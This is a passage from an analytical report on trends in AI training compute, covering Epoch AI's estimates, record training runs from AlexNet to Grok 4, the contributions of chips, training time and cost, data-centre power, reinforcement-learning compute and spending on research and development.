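Epoch AI has also lowered its training compute estimates for AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero. Its earlier analysis described them as the first models above 10²³ FLOP, with more than ten times the compute of any previous model. OpenAI's 300,000-fold increase implies about 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP for AlphaGo Zero. Epoch AI's newer table lists 6.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP for AlphaGo Zero and 3.4 × 10²⁰ for AlphaGo Master, at least 150 times less than before. This may be because the new figures leave out the simulated games, but the table includes no explanation. At these values, AlphaGo Zero would have ranked fifth among the models in the table when it appeared, and AlphaGo Master tenth, so neither would be an outlier.

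If the lower figures are right, several older conclusions are wrong. Compute would have grown only about 1,400-fold from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero, or 4.2× a year instead of 11.5×. GPT-3 would have used nearly 500 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, so Lyzhov's comparison would no longer show a stall. The results that exclude the AlphaGo systems would also be the better guide to growth after 2018.

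The slowdown still holds, because it appears in those results too. Sevilla and Roldán also cite a 2023 analysis by Lohn that found a slowdown after about 2017 using a stricter definition, which counts only models within 10% of the previous record. But Lohn used the same Epoch AI estimates, so this isn't independent confirmation.

Nobody has established why growth slowed in 2018. Sevilla and Roldán suggest that developers could scale up quickly at first because early experiments were small compared with the hardware already available, but that past about 10²² FLOP they needed large dedicated clusters and better chips, which took longer to obtain. In 2022, Sevilla and colleagues listed other possible causes: the global chip shortage, the difficulty of splitting a model across many machines, limited budgets, and large models that companies never made public. The chip shortage began in 2020,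 too late to explain a break in 2018. The difficulty of splitting models across machines fits the timing better, and it is close to Sevilla and Roldán's suggestion.

### How language models caught up

The training compute of notable language models has grown much faster than that of frontier models. Sevilla and Roldán measured growth of 9.5× a year (7.4× to 12.2×) from June 2017, when the transformer appeared, to May 2024. They started in 2017 because they had only 21 compute estimates for earlier language models.

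Transformer-based models initially used far less training compute than the largest models of the time. OpenAI's GPT-1, from June 2018, used 1.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. An image classifier called ResNeXt-101 32x48d, then the largest model in Epoch AI's table, had used about 480 times as much. Less than two years later, GPT-3 used more compute than any previous model, nearly three times the earlier record. Developers could close the gap this quickly because others had already built the hardware and carried out training runs on that scale.

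Catching up adds to the growth rate for as long as it lasts. If a group of models starts a factor R behind a frontier that grows by f a year, and draws level after T years, its compute grows by

f × R^(1/T)

a year in the meantime. With a frontier growing 5× a year, a group that starts 100 times behind and catches up in three years grows 23× a year. Once it reaches the frontier, the extra growth has to stop, because its largest models now set the frontier.

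Sevilla and Roldán found such a break when they looked at the ten largest language models at each date. A single trend line through the whole period gave growth of 10× a year. A kinked line fitted better in 98% of resampled datasets, with its break in June 2020, a few weeks after GPT-3 came out. From then until May 2024, growth was 5.0× a year, with a wide uncertainty interval of 3.1× to 7.3×.

OpenAI's main GPT models show the same change. GPT-2 used about 100 times the compute of GPT-1, GPT-3 about 160 times that of GPT-2, and GPT-4 about 70 times that of GPT-3. Each step was roughly two orders of magnitude, but the gaps between releases grew from 8 months to 15 and then 34, so annual growth fell to 4.5× between GPT-3 and GPT-4. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* estimates that GPT-5 would have needed 10²⁷ FLOP to continue the pattern. According to Epoch AI, GPT-5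 used less compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. A numbered series from a single company is a poor basis for a growth rate. Sevilla and Roldán fitted a line to five flagship GPT models and got 10.9× a year, with an interval from 4× to 63×.

Training compute for each company's ten largest models at any given date has grown at rates closer to those for the field as a whole: 5.3× a year for OpenAI since 2017, 4.9× for Google DeepMind since 2012 and 7.1× for Meta since 2015. The intervals for OpenAI and Meta both reach 10×.

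### How the rate depends on the models counted

The table below compares the main results. The rates up to May 2024 come from Sevilla and Roldán. The others come from Epoch AI's newer pages, except for the rate in the last row, which comes from a line fitted to the record runs in the next table.

| Models counted | Period | Growth per year | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All notable models | 2010 to May 2024 | 4.1× | 3.7× to 4.6× |
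| All notable models | 2010 to September 2025 | 4.7× | 4.3× to 5.2× |
| Top twenty at release | 2010 to May 2024 | 5.4× | 5.0× to 5.9× |
| Top ten at release | 2010 to May 2024 | 5.3× | 4.9× to 5.7× |
| Top five at release | 2010 to May 2024 | 5.3× | 4.9× to 5.8× |
| Top ten, without AlphaGo Master and Zero | 2018 to May 2024 | 4.2× | 3.6× to 4.9× |
| All notable language models | June 2017 to May 2024 | 9.5× | 7.4× to 12.2× |
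| Top ten language models | Mid-2020 to May 2024 | 5.0× | 3.1× to 7.3× |
| Top five language models | Since 2020 | 5× | 4× to 6× |
| Record holders | May 2020 to July 2025 | 4.8× | not calculated |

The length of the top list makes little difference. Sevilla and Roldán tried every length from five to twenty, and the growth rate stayed between 5.15× and 5.44× a year. The rule for deciding which models count as large matters more. The 2022 study compared each model with others from around the same date and counted it as large if its compute was far enough above their average. Applied to the 2024 data, that rule gives 3.7× a year (3.4× to 4.0×), compared with 5.3× for the top ten. Adding many small recent models to the database lowers the average, so more modest systems count as large and the trend flattens, whereas a top-ten list is unaffected.

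Growth rates differ less by field of application. Sevilla and colleagues found doubling times of 6.0 months for vision and 4.8 months for language between 2009 and 2022, with overlapping intervals. Game-playing systems followed no consistent trend.

The right growth rate to use depends on the question. For estimating the size of next year's largest training run, the best choice is the rate for top models since 2018 or 2020, which is 4× to 5× per year. The rate for all notable models is similar, but it mixes huge commercial systems with small academic ones. The 9.5× rate for language models reflects a period of catching up that ended in 2020, so it is unsuitable for forecasts.

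### Record runs from AlexNet to Grok 4

The next table lists each model that used more training compute than any earlier one in Epoch AI's data. If several such models came out on the same day, it includes only the largest. The table starts with AlexNet, although an image-recognition system from July 2012 had used more compute (6.0 × 10¹⁷ FLOP).

| Model | Field | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of previous record |
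|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | Vision | September 2012 | 4.7 × 10¹⁷ | – |
| DistBelief NNLM | Language | January 2013 | 2.6 × 10¹⁸ | 4.3 |
| SPPNet | Vision | June 2014 | 3.4 × 10¹⁸ | 1.3 |
| VGG16 | Vision | September 2014 | 1.2 × 10¹⁹ | 3.5 |
| Seq2Seq LSTM | Language | September 2014 | 5.6 × 10¹⁹ | 4.7 |
| SNM-skip | Language | December 2014 | 3.0 × 10²⁰ | 5.4 |
| AlphaGo Fan | Games | October 2015 | 3.8 × 10²⁰ | 1.3 |
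| AlphaGo Lee | Games | January 2016 | 1.9 × 10²¹ | 5.0 |
| GNMT | Language | September 2016 | 6.6 × 10²¹ | 3.5 |
| ResNeXt-101 32x48d | Vision | May 2018 | 8.7 × 10²¹ | 1.3 |
| Megatron-BERT | Language | September 2019 | 2.2 × 10²² | 2.5 |
| T5-11B | Language | October 2019 | 3.3 × 10²² | 1.5 |
| AlphaStar | Games | October 2019 | 1.1 × 10²³ | 3.3 |
| GPT-3 | Language | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 2.8 |
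| Jurassic-1-Jumbo | Language | August 2021 | 3.7 × 10²³ | 1.2 |
| FLAN 137B | Language | September 2021 | 2.0 × 10²⁴ | 5.4 |
| PaLM | Language | April 2022 | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 1.3 |
| Minerva | Language | June 2022 | 2.7 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 |
| GPT-4 | Multimodal | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 7.8 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Multimodal | November 2023 | 2.2 × 10²⁵ | 1.05 |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Multimodal | December 2023 | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | 2.3 |
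| Grok 3 | Multimodal | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | 7.0 |
| Grok 4 | Multimodal | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 1.4 |

Training compute grew about a billion-fold in the 12.8 years from AlexNet to xAI's Grok 4, or 5.1× a year, but the growth was very uneven. From AlexNet to GNMT it averaged 11× a year, almost the rate that OpenAI reported in 2018. This average doesn't depend on AlphaGo Zero, but it does depend on Epoch AI's figure for GNMT, which is close to the one that Amodei and Hernandez reached with their 32-fold adjustment. Over the next three years the record for training compute rose only 3.3-fold, and then it rose 14-fold in the eight months up to GPT-3.

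The growth from GPT-3 to Grok 4 is simple to calculate:

5.0 × 10²⁶ / 3.1 × 10²³ ≈ 1,600

The two releases are 5.1 years apart, and 1,600^(1/5.1) ≈ 4.2, so record training compute grew about 4.2× a year. If the Grok 4 estimate were wrong by a factor of three in either direction, the rate would be 3.4× or 5.3× a year.

A growth rate calculated from two models also depends on the starting model, and GPT-3 was unusually large for its time. Starting four months earlier with Meena, a Google chatbot that used 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP, raises the result to 4.7× a year. A line fitted through all ten records from GPT-3 to Grok 4 gives 4.8×, because GPT-3 used about twice the compute of the fitted line at that date. The difference between 4.2× and Epoch AI's 5× therefore comes mostly from how the rate is calculated, and does not show that growth slowed after 2020.

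Sevilla and colleagues advise against fitting trends to the models that set compute records, since a few expensive projects can dominate the result. When they fitted such a trend for 2016 to 2022, excluding AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, they found a doubling time of 7.5 months, or 3.0× a year. The records are more useful for showing how irregular the growth has been. Two or three years without much increase would not show that the trend had ended.

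### Since mid-2025

Grok 4 has the largest published training compute estimate in Epoch AI's data. In September 2026, 14 months after Grok 4's release, Epoch AI's online summary of its findings still listed the model as the largest known training run. None of the ten items in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, dated 30 October to 18 November 2026, announces a larger one.

Epoch AI's dashboard, updated on 5 November 2026, still gives growth of 5× a year since 2020 and reports that the trend among the top five models has risen by a factor of about 10,000. At 5× a year, that rise would take 5.7 years, from the start of 2020 to the autumn of 2025. If the trend had continued to November 2026, the factor would have been about 60,000. The measured part of the trend therefore seems to end in 2025, and the pace since then is an assumption.

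If growth continued at 5× a year from Grok 4, the largest run of November 2026 would have used about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The hardware for a run that size exists. According to the same dashboard, the largest known data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the capacity of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. Running all of it for three months at 40% utilisation, with 16-bit numbers, would provide about 4.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP. But companies also use their data centres to serve customers and run experiments, and there is no public evidence that anyone has devoted a whole site this large to one model.

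Epoch AI reports that the capacity of the largest data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown 3.3× a year. At that rate, training runs could keep growing 5× a year only if developers also trained for longer, combined several sites or used a larger share of each one. Epoch AI estimates that spending on compute has grown at similar rates, 4× a year at Anthropic and 3× at OpenAI, but these figures cover all uses of compute, not just training.

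If the LessWrong guess of about 10²⁷ FLOP for Claude Mythos is right, its training run used roughly twice as much compute as Grok 4's. That would be compatible with continued growth, though at somewhat less than 5× a year.

OpenAI has released one piece of direct evidence about its recent models, but it concerns loss, not compute. In late 2026 its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published internal figures for perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text after pre-training and is equivalent to loss. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the figures for GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little, although the models came out almost three years apart. Pre-training began to improve again with GPT-5.3, and perplexity is much lower for GPT-6.2 than for GPT-5.2.

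If training methods improved between 2023 and 2025, OpenAI could have reached the same loss with less pre-training compute than it used for GPT-4. The later improvement could come from more compute, better methods or both. The figures exclude post-training, and OpenAI acknowledges that it tested the models on a small amount of text. These results make it plausible that OpenAI's pre-training compute increased again during 2026, but they are not enough to determine by how much.

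## What has driven the growth in compute

Since 2018, about 40% of the growth in training compute has come from using more chips, about 33% from training for longer and about 27% from using faster chips. Most of the growth has come from higher spending. The cost of the largest training runs has grown 2.4× to 3.5× a year, depending on the estimate, while the amount of computing a dollar buys has grown only about 1.4× to 1.5× a year.

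### Chips, training time and speed

The hardware method estimates training compute by multiplying the number of chips by training time, peak speed per chip and utilisation, so doubling any one of these factors would double the compute. For example, Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips, according to Rahman's *AI training cluster sizes increased by more than 20x since 2016*. Each H100 has a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for 16-bit numbers, so at 40% utilisation the cluster performs about 6.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. At that speed, the model's 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP would take about 67 days.

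Epoch AI fitted a separate exponential trend to each of the first three factors, using models that were among the ten largest at release. The results from 2018 onwards are:

| Factor | Growth per year | 10th to 90th percentile | OOM per year | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69× | 1.50× to 1.91× | 0.23 | 40% |
| Training time | 1.53× | 1.37× to 1.71× | 0.18 | 33% |
| Peak speed per chip | 1.41× | 1.36× to 1.48× | 0.15 | 27% |
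| Product of the three | 3.65× | – | 0.56 | 100% |
| Training compute, measured directly | 4.17× | 3.74× to 4.62× | 0.62 | – |

The ranges come from 500 bootstrap rounds. They cover the middle 80% of results, so they are narrower than the 90% intervals that Epoch AI usually gives.

The shares are calculated from orders of magnitude (OOMs), which can be added together, unlike percentage increases. The annual increases of 69%, 53% and 41% sum to 163%, but the three factors multiply, so together they raise compute by 265% a year. The number of chips grows by 69% a year, which is log₁₀ 1.69 ≈ 0.23 OOM out of a total of 0.56, or about 40%.

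The three rates multiply to 3.65× a year, about an eighth below the measured growth of 4.17×, because some data are missing. A developer may publish its number of chips but not its training time, or the reverse, so each trend is based on a different set of models. If all the trends came from the same models, their slopes in OOM would add up exactly to the slope for compute, because the least-squares slope of a sum is the sum of the slopes. Epoch AI therefore multiplied the three factors for each model with data on all three and fitted a trend to the products. This gave 4.27× a year, with no statistically significant difference from the measured rate.

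Changing the sample has a modest effect. With only the five largest models at each date, the share from the number of chips rises to 48%. Starting in 2017 instead of 2018 raises the growth in chip speed to 1.6× a year.

Utilisation has probably contributed little. Among the 22 models with an estimate, it rose by about 1.1× a year (90% interval: 1.0× to 1.2×). Epoch AI calculated that this would account for 7% of the growth, but left utilisation out because the sample was small. Utilisation also has limited room to grow. A rise from 30% to 50%, the usual range for large runs, would increase compute by only two-thirds.

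The growth in training time is less certain than its interval suggests. In a separate analysis of 38 language models since 2020, each among the five largest at release, Epoch AI found that training time grew 1.4× a year (1.3× to 1.5×). At that rate, with the other two factors unchanged, training time would account for 28% of the growth in compute instead of 33%. Epoch AI has also attributed only a fourfold increase in compute over ten years to longer runs, which is 1.15× a year. These estimates cover different samples and periods, and training time may also have grown much more slowly before 2018 than since.

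### What made the chips faster

Chip speed has risen mostly in steps, as developers moved from one generation of chips to the next. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) presents a dataset of about 500 AI supercomputers covering 2019 to early 2025. It defines an AI supercomputer as a system of AI chips on a single campus with at least 1% of the performance of the leading system at the time. In this dataset, Nvidia's V100 supplied more than 90% of the installed performance between 2019 and 2021. The A100 had become the most common chip by 2023, and the H100 supplied over half of total performance by July 2024. An H100 has about eight times the peak speed of a V100 for 16-bit numbers.

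In the ten leading supercomputers, speed per chip grew 1.6× a year (90% interval 1.5× to 1.7×). The speed of AI chips in general grew only 1.38× a year for 16-bit numbers and 1.28× for 32-bit numbers. Pilz and colleagues think speed per chip grew faster in the leading systems because they mostly use the best chips available.

Part of the improvement within each generation came from tensor cores, circuits that only multiply matrices (grids of numbers). Training a neural network is mostly matrix multiplication. An ordinary processor core does a few multiplications per instruction and uses much of its time and energy fetching numbers and instructions. A tensor core multiplies whole blocks of numbers at once, so a smaller share of its time and energy goes to fetching.

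Chips also became faster by storing numbers less precisely. A 32-bit number is accurate to about seven decimal places (Our World in Data, *GPU computational performance per dollar*, 2025), while the common 16-bit formats keep two or three significant digits. Halving the number of bits halves the data a chip has to move, and the circuits that multiply shorter numbers are much smaller, so more of them fit on a chip. Training tolerates the rounding errors because each update is already a noisy estimate based on a small sample of data. Developers usually keep the most sensitive values, such as running totals, in 32-bit form.

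On the V100, 16-bit arithmetic and tensor cores together raise peak speed roughly eightfold, from about 16 trillion operations per second with ordinary 32-bit arithmetic to 125 trillion. Epoch AI also attributes an eightfold improvement over ten years to lower-precision formats. If compute grew 4× a year over that decade, an eightfold gain would account for about 15% of the growth on a logarithmic scale.

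Epoch AI's training compute figures count 16-bit and 32-bit operations equally. One reason is that the rule C ≈ 6ND can be applied without knowing the number format, which developers often leave out of their papers. Training also requires the same multiplications in either format. If the cheaper format produces an equally good model, it reduces the cost of each operation, not the amount of training. However, counting the formats equally makes hardware harder to compare, because the same chip runs at a different speed in each.

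An alternative measure of compute multiplies the number of operations by the number of bits used to represent each value. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations per second on 16-bit numbers and 2 × 10¹⁵ on 8-bit numbers then has the same score in both formats. Epoch AI uses this measure for the price-performance of chips, but not for training compute.

### What the largest runs cost

The cost of a training run depends heavily on how one accounts for the hardware, because the developer can use the chips again afterwards. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, charge each run only for the value that its chips lose while it lasts:

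cost ≈ value per chip at the start × (chip-hours / 8,760) × r × ln 10

There are 8,760 hours in a year, and r is the rate at which chips lose value. Cottier and colleagues set r at 0.14 OOM a year, their figure for the improvement in computing speed per dollar at 32-bit precision. At that rate, a chip loses nearly half its price in its first two years on sale. A 100-day run then uses up about 9% of the remaining value, or about 5% of the original price. They estimate that GPT-4's hardware cost $800 million to buy, but the training run cost only $40 million in lost value and electricity.

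With this method, the cost of frontier training runs grew 2.4× a year from 2016 to the end of 2023, with a 90% interval of 2.0× to 2.9×. The estimate is based on 41 models. Costs are less certain for models trained on Google's own chips (TPUs), because Google had never sold them and Cottier and colleagues had to estimate their price. Leaving out those models raises growth to about 3× a year. Using cloud rental prices instead of depreciation roughly doubles the average cost but gives a similar growth rate of 2.5× a year.

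On average, 44% of the cost of a training run went on AI chips, 29% on other server components, 17% on the network between servers and 9% on energy. These figures leave out wages. Cottier and colleagues found that research and engineering staff accounted for 29–49% of the total development cost of four models, including GPT-3 and GPT-4.

More recent estimates of cost growth are higher. In an Epoch AI summary, costs for the largest models double every eight months, or grow 2.8× a year, and the Epoch AI dashboard of November 2026 gives 3.5× a year. The dashboard does not state the period covered or an uncertainty interval, so cost growth may have accelerated, or the two figures may cover different models.

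The cost of the most expensive known training run has risen more slowly than 3.5× a year. A chart by Poleg, based on Epoch AI's data, shows that this record has risen roughly tenfold since GPT-4, reaching hundreds of millions of dollars by July 2026. Growth of 3.5× a year would have raised it about 65-fold. But few of the largest newer models have a published cost estimate, and models without one can't raise the record.

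Companies paid for most of this expansion. Pilz and colleagues found that companies' share of the AI supercomputer performance in their dataset rose from less than 40% in 2019 to about 80% in 2025. The performance of the leading company systems grew 2.7× a year, compared with 1.9× for government and university systems. Pilz and colleagues describe a cycle in which investment produced more capable models, which attracted users and further investment.

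### How far each dollar goes

If spending on a run grows by one factor and the computing that a dollar buys grows by another, compute grows by their product. For price-performance, Epoch AI divides the total speed of the AI chips sold in each quarter by the total paid for them, after adjusting for inflation and number format. From early 2023 to the end of 2025, this rose 1.49× a year, with a 90% interval of 1.36× to 1.66×. Combined with the dashboard's cost growth, it gives

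3.5 × 1.49 ≈ 5.2

This is close to the measured growth in training compute for frontier language models, 5× a year. It is a weak test, though, because the interval for compute growth is 4× to 6×, and any price-performance growth from 1.15× to 1.71× a year would give a result within it. The cost and compute figures are also not fully independent, because analysts often calculate both from the same chip-hours, multiplying by a price to get cost and by a speed to get compute.

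The growth rates also cover different periods, starting in 2020 for compute and in 2023 for price-performance. Using a longer history of hardware, Epoch AI estimates that price-performance grows 1.35× a year (1.25× to 1.47×), which would lower the product to 4.7×.

Progress was uneven even within the shorter window: price-performance rose only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. During the slower period, a developer who wanted 5× more compute a year from newly bought chips had to spend nearly 5× as much money.

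Newer chips cost more but deliver more performance per dollar. Nvidia's GB300, a Blackwell chip, costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did at its launch in 2016, but delivers roughly 200 times the performance. Google's TPU v6e offers 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as the GB300. Much of this advantage may exist because Epoch AI prices a TPU at what Google pays its manufacturing partners, while a GB300's price includes Nvidia's large profit margin.

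The older estimate that costs grew 2.4× a year roughly matches the growth in compute once the switch to lower-precision formats is included. Cottier and colleagues assumed that 32-bit price-performance improved 1.38× a year, which on its own would bring growth in compute to only 3.3× a year. Lower precision gave an eightfold gain, equivalent to a further factor of 1.23 a year if spread evenly over ten years, which raises the total to 4.1×. Sevilla and Roldán's preferred estimate for frontier models from 2018 to May 2024 was 4.2×.

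Chip-hours provide a rough check on the cost estimates. They are the number of chips multiplied by the training time, and they grew 1.69 × 1.53 ≈ 2.6× a year. If the price per chip rose about 1.2× a year, the average rate between the P100 and the GB300, costs would have grown about 3.1× a year, which is between the two estimates. Under either estimate, spending contributed more to the growth in compute than better price-performance did. Spending accounts for about three-quarters of the growth on a logarithmic scale with the dashboard's rates, and price-performance accounts for the rest.

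### Larger clusters and their power

The performance of the ten leading AI supercomputers grew 2.5× a year between 2019 and March 2025, according to Pilz and colleagues. The next table compares the trends in the leading systems with the change from Summit, a US government machine that led in January 2019, to xAI's Colossus, which led in March 2025.

| | Summit | Colossus | Growth per year between the two | Trend for the ten leading systems |
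|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 27,648 | 200,000 | 1.4× | 1.6× |
| Peak 16-bit FLOP/s | 3.5 × 10¹⁸ | 2.0 × 10²⁰ | 1.9× | 2.5× |
| Power | 13 MW | 300 MW | 1.7× | 2.0× |
| Hardware cost (2025 dollars) | $200 million | $7 billion | 1.8× | 1.9× |

(A footnote in the paper gives Summit ten times this speed, but 27,648 V100s at 125 trillion operations per second each total 3.5 × 10¹⁸ operations per second.) The trend is steeper than the growth between the two machines because Summit was unusually large for its time. Pilz and colleagues estimate that their data cover only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity and about half of the systems used for the 25 largest training runs.

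Power grew more slowly than performance because performance per watt rose 1.34× a year, almost entirely through more efficient chips. Savings on cooling and power conversion contributed less than 5% a year. Performance grew 2.5× a year and costs grew 1.9×, so performance per dollar rose about 1.32× a year, close to the longer-run estimate of 1.35×.

These larger machines and longer training runs are enough to explain the growth in training compute. The performance of the leading company-owned systems grew 3.0× a year, measured in the fastest number format each chip supports. Training times grew 1.4× a year, according to the estimate Pilz and colleagues used. Multiplied together, these rates give growth of 4.2× a year. Throughout the period, the largest company systems had about ten times the performance that the largest training runs needed.

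Between September 2024 and May 2026, the computing capacity of the largest AI data center rose from 100,000 to 760,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI, and the record changed hands several times among xAI, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists the New Carlisle site that Amazon runs for Anthropic as the largest in November 2026, at 1,037 MW, followed by Colossus 2 at 946 MW and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene at 824 MW.

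These figures cover only the computing hardware, whereas the 300 MW for Colossus includes cooling and other overheads. If overheads add 20%, as Epoch AI usually assumes for Amazon, New Carlisle would need about 1,240 MW, four times as much as Colossus 20 months earlier. That is growth of 2.3× a year, slightly above the earlier trend. But about one in five of Epoch AI's power estimates is wrong by more than a factor of 1.4, and an error of that size in the New Carlisle figure would put the rate at 1.9× or 2.9×.

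Colossus 2 has the most computing capacity, although New Carlisle has more power. Colossus 2's 1.5 million H100-equivalents need about 630 watts each. The original Colossus needed about 1,070 watts per chip, assuming cooling and other overheads added 40% to the hardware's own power use, as Epoch AI does for companies outside the largest cloud providers. A site's total capacity can overstate what is available for a single training run, because Epoch AI counts nearby buildings as one data centre even if no network connects them.

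## Compute that the training figures leave out

Training compute covers only the run that produced a released model. In 2024 such runs took about 10% of OpenAI's spending on computing for research and development (R&D), which excludes the cost of serving users. The rest went on other work such as experiments, basic research and generating training data. Within the final run, a growing share of compute has gone to reinforcement learning since late 2024. The rule C ≈ 6ND leaves out that share when D counts only pre-training tokens. A model can therefore take less training compute than its predecessor, as GPT-5 probably did, and still be much better.

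### Why GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-5 in August. Until GPT-5, each GPT model had used more training compute than the one before it. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that GPT-5 very likely used less than GPT-4.5.

OpenAI has not published a compute figure for either model. For GPT-4.5, Epoch AI had better evidence about the hardware than about FLOP. Satellite images and an outside estimate of a Microsoft site in Goodyear, Arizona, suggested a cluster of 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips, and the run probably lasted 90 to 165 days in 2024. Epoch AI assumed a price of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The geometric middle of each range gives

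63,000 chips × 122 days × 24 hours ≈ 185 million chip-hours

or about $390 million. At 40% utilisation this would be 2.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly 13 times the estimate for GPT-4. Epoch AI offers no such calculation for GPT-5. It reasons that OpenAI started from a smaller model and could not have expanded post-training enough to make up the difference.

Before September 2024, most language models received about 100 times as much pre-training as post-training. In Epoch AI's illustration, GPT-4.5 took $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training, though the $200 million is on the low side, as a footnote in the same analysis expects the cost to be only slightly below Grok 4's $500 million. Tripling pre-training would have added $400 million, compared with $4 million for tripling post-training. With the new techniques for training reasoning models, which work through a problem at length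 before answering, tripling post-training was at least as useful as tripling pre-training. Epoch AI estimates that these techniques let a developer cut pre-training about tenfold without losing performance, so $22 million of training could match the results of $202 million. The tenfold figure comes from limited data and depends on the benchmark.

Better post-training let OpenAI beat GPT-4.5 with less compute. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI didn't apply the same techniques to GPT-4.5 itself because it had too little time. Post-training a large model takes many experiments, each slower and more expensive than on a small one, and it needs high-quality data that takes time to design and collect. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding. Josh You, an Epoch AI analyst, told Transformer that he believes OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude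 3.6 Sonnet and regarded this as a disaster. People had also been expecting GPT-5 since late 2023, and GPT-4.5 was probably an earlier attempt at it. A smaller model is also cheaper to serve, but Epoch AI is unsure how much this mattered, because OpenAI could have trained a large model and distilled it into a small one.

GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5 when experiments are included, since OpenAI's spending on R&D compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025.

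In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3, used less than three times GPT-4's training compute. At 5× a year, the growth rate for the largest runs, training compute would have increased 56-fold over that period. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth used more than three times GPT-4's training compute but did not clearly outperform its rivals.

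Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to use much more training compute than GPT-5 and probably more than GPT-4.5. It reasoned that once post-training made up a large part of the total, OpenAI could not expand it much further without a large increase in total compute, and that new data centres such as Stargate Abilene would supply more chips. It also said that a shortage of good pre-training data or of reinforcement-learning tasks could prevent the increase. The fall in perplexity from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 fits the prediction but does not prove it.

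### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and an update makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Generating an attempt takes about 2N operations per token, and learning from it takes another 6N, as in pre-training. The total is about 8N per token, or more if the developer discards some attempts.

FLOP counts also understate how much of a developer's hardware reinforcement learning occupies, because each operation takes more chip time than in pre-training. A model writes one token at a time, and the chip has to read the parameters from memory again at each step, so its arithmetic units are idle much of the time. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume utilisation of 15–35% for pre-training. For reinforcement learning they give 5–20%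 in the main text and 1–10% in the appendix. At the geometric mean of each range, a FLOP of reinforcement learning takes 2.3 times as much chip time as a FLOP of pre-training under the main-text assumption, and about seven times as much under the appendix assumption.

Few developers have disclosed how much compute they use for reasoning training. DeepSeek reported in 2025 that this training took about 147,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H800s for its R1 model. The base model, DeepSeek-V3, had taken 2.79 million, so the reasoning training added about 5%. For OpenAI's first reasoning models, Epoch AI could only assume a range of 1–30% of the base model's compute. When xAI presented Grok 4 in July 2025, it said it had carried out reinforcement learning on the scale of pre-training. If that means equal chip time, reinforcement learning accounted for only 12–30% of Grok 4's FLOP under Denain and Wu's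 assumptions.

Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers could increase the compute used for this kind of post-training tenfold every four months. At that rate, it would grow from 1% of pre-training compute in September 2024 to 10% in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and 100% in May, two months before Grok 4. The disclosed figures roughly fit this estimate, but they come from two companies and may not measure the same thing.

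Such growth could last only while reinforcement learning was a small part of total training compute. Tripling reinforcement learning compute raises a model's training compute by 2% if it starts at 1% of pre-training, by 18% if it starts at 10%, and by 100% if the two are equal. Tenfold growth every four months is 1,000-fold growth a year. If a developer already uses as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training, and its total training compute grows 5× a year, reinforcement learning could grow at most tenfold over the next year, even if the developer gave up pre-training entirely. In September 2025 Epoch AI concluded that the fast growth could not continue for much more than a year.

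There is also the question of how much further reinforcement learning improves a model. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues spent more than 400,000 chip-hours on experiments for *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), and fitted S-shaped curves to the results:

score = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R₀ is the score before reinforcement learning, A is the ceiling that the score approaches, and C is the compute used. C_mid is the compute at which the model has achieved half of the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the score rises. If B is 1, using ten times C_mid achieves 91% of the possible gain, and another tenfold increase adds only eight percentage points.

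Khatri and colleagues found that some training methods have a higher ceiling than others. Many details, such as how a method averages the loss or orders the tasks, mostly affect how much compute it needs to approach its ceiling. A method that beats another in a short run can therefore do worse in a long one. For stable methods, a curve fitted to the early part of a run predicted the rest well, including in one run of 100,000 chip-hours. That run was smaller than the training behind R1, so it is uncertain whether the curves hold at the scale of Grok 4. Each ceiling is also specific to a base model and set of tasks, and a developer may be able to raise it by changing either.

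### Experiments and discarded runs

Before a final run, developers test ideas in smaller runs, rehearse the large one and train some models they never release. Epoch AI used press reports on OpenAI's finances to estimate what this cost the company in 2024. OpenAI spent $3 billion on training compute and $1.8 billion on serving users. It also recorded $1 billion for research compute, which was one year's share of an expense spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, so it put the full research expense at $2 billion and total R&D compute, including training, at $5 billion.

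To find the part that went to final runs, Epoch AI added up the estimated costs of the models that OpenAI released or announced from the second quarter of 2024 to the first quarter of 2025. This period is shifted later to allow for the time between training and release. The total was about $500 million, most of it for GPT-4.5.

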